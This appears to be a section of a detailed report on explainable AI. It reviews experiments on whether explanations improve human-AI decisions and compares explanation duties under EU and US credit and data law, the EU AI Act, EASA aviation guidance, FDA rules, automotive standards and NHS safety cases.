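*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Adding an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

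Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. Combining them beat either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The table gives accuracy in five experiments.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, with explanations | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | Bansal and colleagues, from earlier work |
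| Income category, with explanations | 65% | 75% | 73% | Bansal and colleagues, from earlier work |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The table also helps explain why earlier studies reported that explanations worked. When the AI is far better than the person, anything that persuades the person to agree with the AI raises the score, whether or not the person understands the AI better.

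In October 2026, the same researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, such as chatbots (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

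That finding is a reason to look again at explanations in ordinary language, but it doesn't show that they caused the gains. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, did not correct for the number of comparisons, and warn that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. The gains would also be larger if people were more willing to follow a strong AI.

### When explanations helped

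The clearest recent example of explanations helping specialists comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each to diagnose. Some worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats. Those who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not do significantly better than those who worked alone.

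Part of the advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, although that left fewer cases in which the advice could make a difference.

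Spitzer and colleagues' results for wrong diagnoses give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% of those with little or no explanation. They followed 63.3% to 80.0% of wrong diagnoses that were at the top of the ranked list. Each figure is based on only a few cases, since GPT-4 got four to seven of the 20 wrong, depending on the format.

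Explanations are more likely to help when people can easily check the answer. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explaining the AI's choice on book reviews raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, whereas on the other two tasks explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, and the researchers suspect that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on it less. This is a single result and the interpretation is tentative, but it is plausible. A highlighted sentence takes seconds to read and may settle the question. An operator who learns that an alarm depended on one pressure sensor can look at a second gauge. A doctor shown a heat map over a lung has nothing comparable to check unless the finding is visible once pointed out.

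The type of explanation may matter too. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of clinicians assessing explanations. In several, explanations based on similar examples or named medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Feature attributions, including heat maps, more often improved only clinicians' opinions. The reviewers call this research "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

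Some favourable results come from tests that could not detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so following it always gave the right answer. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes, also included wrong advice. With saliency maps, wrong predictions lowered participants' confidence more and correct predictions raised it more. A good explanation should have these effects, but the differences were uncertain, and accuracy followed similar trends with and without the maps.

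### From the laboratory to the control room

Expertise does not seem to protect people from bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues' participants were practising clinicians, and the biased models still lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11 points. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. Experiments on crowdworkers may therefore understate how much AI helps professionals, but this finding is not specific to explanations.

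Time pressure is harder to study with a survey. The step-by-step explanations in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words, which take about 45 seconds to read. The operator in the Tempe crash had no time for any explanation, and someone with ten seconds can perhaps take in one short phrase. People with less time also have fewer chances to check the advice, so they would probably follow or ignore it out of habit.

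Errors are also more frequent in experiments than in most working systems. The AI was wrong on 8 of Bansal and colleagues' 50 reviews, and participants learned the right answer after each review. A plant's model might be wrong once in several thousand cases, and the operator might not find out for hours. People who almost never see a mistake have little reason to keep checking, so over-reliance could be worse in operation. But operators know their plant and have more at stake than a participant's small bonus.

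Control-room experiments can reproduce more of these conditions. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) placed 92 people, most of them chemical-engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The four groups had different combinations of alarm management, on-screen procedures and AI support. They didn't differ in whether the AI explained its advice, so this design can test the value of an AI assistant as a whole but can't isolate the effect of its explanations.

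A plant with a training simulator could isolate that effect by giving some operators the model's advice alone and others the advice with an explanation, under realistic time limits. The test would include scenarios in which the model is wrong. The plant should score those separately, so that better decisions when the model is right don't obscure failures to catch its errors. It could also test two simpler measures from the apartment experiments: warning operators that the current readings are unusual and, where time allows, asking for their own judgement before they see the model's.

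## What does the law require to be explained?

The law requires some organisations to explain a model's output, whether or not the explanation improves anyone's decision. The explanation they must give depends on who is asking. In the EU's AI Act, the *provider* is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What | Applies from |
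|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation that controls the data | Person the data describe | Logic, significance and likely consequences of an automated decision | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender | Consumer | How it assessed creditworthiness | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Regulators | Technical documentation | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
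| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions and means of human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Lender | Applicant | Principal reasons for a refusal | 1970s |

None of these rules prescribes SHAP, heat maps or any other method, so each organisation has to choose one and defend its choice.

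### A ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The leading European ruling on this right concerns a customer, known in the case as CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The Austrian operator refused her because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

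The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. It held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

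That suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The word "actually" means that the Court asked for faithfulness as well as clarity, though it didn't set a test for faithfulness.

An organisation that believes answering would reveal its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs its interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

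Earlier national rulings often required less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes decisions in Amsterdam and Austria under which companies had to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. For the alarm model, that would be like telling an operator that pressure usually matters most, but not what set off this alarm. Aggregate weights alone are probably no longer enough, since the Court's test concerns one person's data and one result.

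The GDPR right has two limits that matter for safety. It covers only personal data, so it doesn't apply to a plant alarm that reads pressure and temperature. It also covers only fully automated decisions, but the Court read that condition broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. It held that a credit score itself counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### Reasons for refusing credit

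Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold. It applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result. Consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision. EU member states have had to apply these rules through national law since 20 November 2026.

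Górski finds the content of this right "anything but clear". A lender might think it enough to mention that it used an AI system, to list the data it used, or to describe how each item affected this applicant. Courts will probably look to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment for guidance, since the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's.

US law sets a simpler requirement. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. But according to the official commentary on the regulation, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a letter may give "length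 of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of picking the reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. An invented example shows that the two can disagree:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
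|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The applicant falls furthest short on payment history (by 15 points) when compared with people who narrowly passed, but on income (by 20 points) when compared with all applicants. A letter giving either reason would be acceptable. This is the baseline problem from feature attribution, and the lender may choose either baseline without telling the applicant which one it used.

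A black-box model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender needs an attribution method to find the reasons for a decision. In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. In a 2023 circular, it wrote that lenders may not tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one.

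The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender would need to check the current status of both circulars before relying on them. The duty to give specific reasons applies regardless, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars only explained how the bureau read those rules, and their most useful addition was the explicit warning about post-hoc methods.

### What the AI Act adds

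Most of the AI Act's explanation duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of policing. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment.

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare a technical file on the system's design, logic and performance. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and requires the provider to supply instructions. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it.

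Article 14 comes closest to entitling a plant operator to an explanation, although the provider's duty concerns the system's design and is not owed to the operator personally. The article also mentions over-reliance ("automation bias"), so a provider who adds a heat map to meet Article 14 should test whether the map makes over-reliance worse, as some explanations did in experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

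These duties were to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready.

Under the same regulation, Articles 11, 13 and 14 will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements would cover a plant alarm sold as a safety component of a machine.

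It also narrowed what counts as a safety component. The component's purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or its failure must endanger them. The alarm model meets that definition. A model that tunes the same plant's energy use would meet it only if a malfunction could hurt someone or damage something.

### When does Article 86 apply?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

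The right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies from 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it did not delay this right, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page places in Chapter IX.

The right probably has little practical effect before 2 December 2027, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act, although one could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. This rule covers every scoring model in use today and any new copies of it, but systems intended for public authorities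 must comply by August 2030.

So anyone who gets an adverse decision today should rely on the GDPR or, for credit, on the national law that implements the directive. Enforcement of the AI Act was also at an early stage when the Act became generally applicable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that only a few member states had notified the Commission of their national contact points.

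Article 86 also leaves out most safety-critical systems. It excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also doesn't extend to the products in Annex I, which include medical devices. It does cover software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, because that is listed elsewhere in Annex III.

Credit applicants may not benefit much either. Article 86(3) limits the article to cases where EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore takes precedence in credit scoring. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc likewise predicts that the article will have limited effect alongside the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI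 decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must let people challenge decisions effectively.

### Why the cases come from credit

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, alongside safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. Most of the case law on explanation comes from credit decisions, which are not safety functions.

A refused applicant knows that someone made a decision, that it used her data and whom to ask about it. She also has rights to information that she can enforce in court. A worker whose alarm failed to sound receives no notice of a decision. After an accident, investigators and courts usually ask whether the system was defective and whether the company tested and supervised it properly, as the NTSB did after the crash in Tempe. They may examine the model to answer these questions, but an injured person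 can raise them without invoking a right to explanation.

Credit cases also differ from safety cases in timing, since an applicant can reread a letter and reply weeks later, while a plant operator may have only seconds. Górski also reports that banks often choose models simple enough for their staff to work with, so many of these disputes are more about secrecy than complexity. The Dun & Bradstreet test is still a good standard for explaining any single decision, because an operator also needs an explanation that is true to the model and short enough to use.

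### Matching methods to duties

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which methods suit which articles. They rated ten post-hoc methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, which they sorted into faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A legal expert on the team then decided which properties each article requires. For each group of properties, the method's score is

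w = Σ λₛ × ratingₛ / Σ λₛ

with the ratings divided by 5. The weight λₛ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. The method's total is the average of w over the groups that the article requires. A method scores zero if it explains the wrong thing for the purpose, such as a method for single decisions when the article calls for documentation of the whole model.

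Article 86 requires an explanation to leave out irrelevant factors and include the relevant ones. SHAP got 5 for both, so its faithfulness score is 1. It got 4 for stability, which is mandatory, and 4 for resistance to manipulation, which is a partial requirement, so its robustness score is 0.8. It got 3 for using few features, which gives 0.6 for complexity. The average is 0.80. The same calculation for three other methods gives:

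| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11, with 0.76.

These figures look more precise than they are. The ratings are expert judgements based on published studies. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then changed every one. Sovrano and colleagues state that the totals don't prove compliance. They found that raising or lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2 left the ranking unchanged, but this doesn't test the ratings themselves.

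SHAP's lead depends on its two top marks for faithfulness. If both were 3, its total for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. A lower mark would be easy to defend, given SHAP's results in Katakam's benchmark. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP can be uninformative about other cases, which matters here because someone who wants to contest a decision often needs to know how the model treats those cases.

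The ranking may also undervalue counterfactuals. DiCE got the lowest mark for stability because repeated runs can produce different answers. But if an applicant learns that either a higher income or a smaller loan would have changed the result, both statements are true and easy to check. The Court's suggestion in Dun & Bradstreet also points towards this kind of explanation.

The comparison doesn't include readable models, such as short scorecards, whose points already show the lender's reasons. For a black box, a sensible answer to an applicant would include a counterfactual that the lender has checked on the model, the main factors, and the baseline they were measured against.

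*How should AI decisions be explained?*, a 2024 paper by Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and others, examined data protection, product liability and company directors' duties under European and German law. It found that each area calls for explanations with different properties. It concluded that current methods don't fully meet any of these needs, mainly because users can't tell how correct an explanation is or how confident to be in it.

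### Justification in place of explanation

Górski thinks searching for the right explanation method is a mistake when the explanation is for a consumer. He argues that these methods were built for developers, and that passing their output to the public produces a "regulatory fiction", in which the company complies on paper but the consumer learns nothing useful. He cites research in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. He doubts that even full source code would help an applicant.

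Górski's alternative borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science. The *context of discovery* is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the *context of justification* covers the reasons they can give for it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe her mood or the firing patterns of her neurons. She can't just cite an expert witness, and Górski thinks a bank similarly shouldn't just cite a credit score.

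For example, if a bank refused an applicant a loan, a SHAP chart might show her "debt ratio: −0.31". In a justification, the bank would tell her that repayments would take 52% of her income, that its limit is 40%, and that she can send proof if she has since paid off another loan. The justification is more useful, and she could challenge the figure, the limit or the way the bank applied it.

A justification can be plausible but unfaithful. If the black box refused her because of her postcode, the letter about her debt ratio would hide the real cause, and she would waste effort contesting the wrong point. But if the bank has a firm 40% limit, that rule alone justifies the refusal and the model was unnecessary.

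Górski mentions *Loomis*, a US case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of the secret COMPAS score in sentencing because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. The defendant still couldn't find out how the score had been calculated or how much it had influenced the judge.

Justification therefore works better alongside explanation than in place of it. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires an organisation to explain the principles it actually applied, so a well-argued letter isn't enough by itself. The bank can test its letter by rerunning the model with the applicant's debt ratio lowered to 40%. If the result is still a refusal, the stated reason doesn't fully explain the decision, and the bank needs to look further before it sends the letter.

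### Who holds the evidence?

That test assumes that the bank can run the model, but the model often belongs to a supplier. The organisation dealing with the affected person then owes an explanation that it has no means to produce. Górski points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relied on automated risk assessments that they couldn't explain and that contributed to discrimination against families.

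Data protection law deals with part of this problem by placing the duty to explain on the company that has the model. In the SCHUFA case, the Court noted that a lender who buys a score generally doesn't have the information needed to explain it. If the score itself counts as a decision, the credit agency has to explain it. This is also why CK's case concerned Dun & Bradstreet and not the phone operator. But this approach works only if the score largely determines the outcome. If a bank treats the score as one of many considerations, the agency can argue that it made no decision.

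Article 86 of the AI Act takes the opposite approach and requires the deployer to explain. The deployer depends on the instructions it gets under Article 13, which have to describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". A provider might argue that its system has no such ability, so there is nothing to describe. The deployer could still tell the applicant that the score was 480 and the threshold 500, but not why the score was 480.

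Article 25(4) requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Under Article 25(2), if a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes an exception for providers who expressly ruled out such a change, which appears to apply to this duty.

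The Omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This gives suppliers a reason to comply, but Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so until December 2027 at the earliest, a company gets only the access it negotiates.

The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor, the power to order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. It can enforce its orders with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. This power covers AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It also covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, except for safety components in regulated products or critical infrastructure, which stay with national authorities.

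A plant or hospital that buys a black-box model should therefore use the contract to secure the access it needs to explain the model's decisions. At a minimum, it needs the right to run the model on altered inputs, the reference data used to compute any feature scores, and continued access to old versions. If a supplier replaces its model in April and deletes the old one, nobody can rerun a decision from March that the buyer has to explain.

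## What do safety regulators ask of an explanation?

Safety regulators decide whether a product may enter service, so they ask for most of their evidence before it makes any real decisions. Explanations count towards that evidence to different degrees in aviation, medicine and road transport, and aviation regulators have the most detailed expectations.

### Two kinds of explanation in aviation

Engineers normally certify aircraft software by tracing every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why this doesn't work for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and learned weights that no requirements document specifies. Nobody can point to the part of the network that fulfils a given requirement. The paper attributes the difficulty partly to unpredictability, but that is a smaller problem, because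 a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input.

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, set out its response in *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), which is guidance and not yet law. It separates two kinds of explanation. *Development and post-operation* explanations are for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want detail about the model's inner workings. *Operational* explanations are for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff, who need to understand a result while they work. The paper lists 19 objectives for the developer:

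| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 to 03 | Identify who needs explanations besides the users, and why, then document the methods chosen |
| EXP-04 to 08 | Report the model's confidence, monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and record the results |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| EXP-10 to 14 | Decide which outputs need explaining to users, and make the explanations clear, relevant and suitably detailed |
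| EXP-15 and 16 | Decide when explanations appear, and supply more on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Train users to respond to the monitoring, and warn them of unsafe operating conditions |

For engineers, explanations should at least help strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviour. EASA mentions saliency maps and local surrogates only as examples of possible methods. It regards explanation as impractical until developers have established confidence in the model's performance.

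For users, an explanation is relevant if it helps them judge whether a decision is appropriate. It might give the system's goal, the weight of each factor or the source of the data. Two pilots discussing the weather, for example, need to know whether their information comes from the same source.

EASA suggests that users who trust the system may accept less detailed explanations. That advice risks over-reliance, since people who trust a system too much most need a reason to check it.

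The timing of an explanation depends on the action. If a system can lower the landing gear, it should inform the crew beforehand, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows it to come afterwards. During the situation, the crew has to rely on what it learned about the system in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

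EASA's objective EXP-17, on validity, comes closest to requiring faithfulness. It is a single sentence, and EASA doesn't suggest how to meet it, although it suggests ways to meet most of the other objectives on explanations for users.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out an assurance case for a simulation of UK airspace in which AI agents direct aircraft. The case includes the claim that the agents can explain their plans accurately enough. The simulation displays each plan as the flight strips that controllers use, and experts' assessments of the agents' planning are expected to establish validity. Experts can tell whether a plan is good, but that doesn't establish that the agent is following it. Comparing the displayed plans with the instructions the agents later issue would be a better test.

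How much users need to know also depends on the system's authority. EASA asks for no new kind of explanation at Level 1A, where AI only enhances existing displays. It starts asking for one at Level 1B, where AI helps people decide. At Level 3B the system acts without a user, so no operational explanation is needed, but engineers and investigators need explanations at every level.

EASA doesn't rely on explanations to make the most dangerous uses acceptable. Aviation engineers grade components by how serious their failure could be, from level A (catastrophic) downwards. Initially, EASA will accept models trained on labelled examples only below level B, and models trained without labels only at level D.

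### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the proposals respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should keep aviation as safe as it is now. They turn the concept paper's approach into general specifications for all of aviation.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as calling operational explainability a key element, so that operators understand a system's limits and can step in. EASA's proposal keeps a cap on how critical an AI system may be and requires traceable records for investigators. It also bars models from learning in service and requires updates to go through a documented change process. This makes explanations easier to check, because the model in use stays the same as the one engineers examined until the next approved update.

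The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. EASA's published approach is more permissive and allows a neural network if the surrounding evidence is good enough for the risk.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. According to EASA (2026), it also covers Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent. If nobody is available to receive an explanation, more depends on monitoring and records. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026.

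EASA still has to connect the general rules to the existing rules for each part of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026. That proposal had not appeared by 10 September, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first. EASA's schedule, presented in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller), gives this phase until 2027. ED-324, the industry standard that engineers would use alongside the rules, had a target date of December 2026.

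In an overview presented to Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) said that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and that authorities should ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. For example, an explanation that a pilot can follow in cruise may be useless during an engine failure.

### Advice that a clinician can check

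In the United States, the possibility of checking a recommendation can determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
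3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

A chest X-ray classifier fails the first condition no matter how good its heat maps are. For software that reads patient records, the fourth condition is usually the hardest to meet. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends showing the clinician what patient information the software used and what was missing.

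A developer could supply all of this without a SHAP chart. If the model is a points score, the clinician could add up the points and check the result, but if it is a black box, the material only describes how the developer built and tested it. The clinician still can't trace how this patient's data led to this recommendation, so it is debatable whether reading the material counts as reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

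The FDA's guidance does not exempt time-critical uses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Software that warns of an imminent stroke or sepsis therefore remains a regulated device, even with an excellent explanation. EASA also recognizes that time is short in an emergency, but it lets the explanation come later, while the FDA requires the developer to meet the rules for devices.

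In the same revision, the FDA relaxed its earlier view that exempt software should offer several options. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could make clinicians more likely to over-rely on the software, since they see no alternative to compare with its advice.

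For AI that does count as a device, the FDA issued a draft in January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency accepts that explanation tools may help users but warns that they can seriously mislead users if the developer hasn't designed and validated the tools for them. Developers should therefore test the explanations too. The FDA planned to finalise the draft in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, so developers should check whether a final version has replaced it. The warning is sensible either way, because heat maps did little to help clinicians catch biased models in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

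### Road vehicles

Automotive standards provide less guidance on explanations. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The failure to recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, as in Tempe, falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It calls for developers to argue, with evidence, that the AI's errors don't create an unreasonable risk.

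Explainability can support this argument, as can other properties such as robustness. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't prescribe an explanation method or require an explanation for the driver. A related technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), discusses transparency and explainability as factors that affect risk, but technical reports contain no requirements. A manufacturer could therefore build its case mainly on driving tests, simulation and limits on where the car operates.

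### What a recorder has to store

Investigators need to reconstruct what happened, and here the requirements are more concrete. Under EXP-09, recording should start automatically no later than the system does and continue for as long as it operates. For an accident investigation, EASA expects the data to be sufficient to:

- reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs;
- identify when communication or cooperation between the system and the user deteriorated, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation;
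- identify unexpected behaviour that helps to explain the accident.

On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. Investigators also need tools to convert the data into a readable form. The AI system does not have to do the recording itself, and EASA often prefers a separate recorder.

Investigators can use the inputs and outputs in this record to produce explanations later, which makes this data more useful than a SHAP chart of every decision. EASA doesn't ask for the charts. If the log records that all three signs were present and the alarm model scored 0.9, an investigator with the model can calculate any of the explanations in this report. Nobody can recover the readings from a log that contains only "pressure +0.45, temperature +0.35", or even tell which baseline the software used. To repeat the decision, the investigator also needs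 the exact version of the model and any preprocessing applied to the inputs.

Road vehicles again have a narrower requirement. UN Regulation No. 157, for cars that keep their lane automatically, requires a recorder to store events such as activation, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. Each record includes the date and time and, where appropriate, a coded reason, such as the driver being unavailable.

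Such a record helps settle whether the car or the driver was in control. Its list of events doesn't include the labels a classifier assigns, so it wouldn't show the five seconds in which the software in the Tempe crash switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown". Those labels would have to come from the manufacturer's own logs.

### Explanations in a safety case

Two standards for England's health service, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a hazard log and a safety case showing that the remaining risks are acceptable, but neither defines what evidence about an AI model's reasoning to include. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a way to include explanations in these safety cases. Gigiu is an independent researcher, and the proposal isn't NHS policy.

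The proposal adds explanation evidence at five checkpoints. The right-hand column below gives a more direct test of the same point, but is not part of the proposal.

| Checkpoint | Explanation evidence | More direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | SHAP scores averaged over many patients | Error rates for patients with unusual symptoms |
| Validation | SHAP or LIME scores for single patients | Change one reading and rerun the model |
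| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' reviews of heat maps or other explanations | Clinicians' decisions with and without explanations, including when the model is wrong |
| Release | Summary linking explanations to remaining risks | Results of the tests above |
| Monitoring in use | Changes in feature scores over time | Missed cases and false alarms over time |

Gigiu illustrates the process with a simulated sepsis warning system. SHAP scores showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white-cell count, and too little to breathing rate and lactate, which builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. The safety team logged this as a hazard because the model might miss patients whose sepsis looked unusual. After the developers added data and retrained the model, the new SHAP scores looked more balanced and the LIME scores matched medical expectations. Both sets of scores went into the safety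 case.

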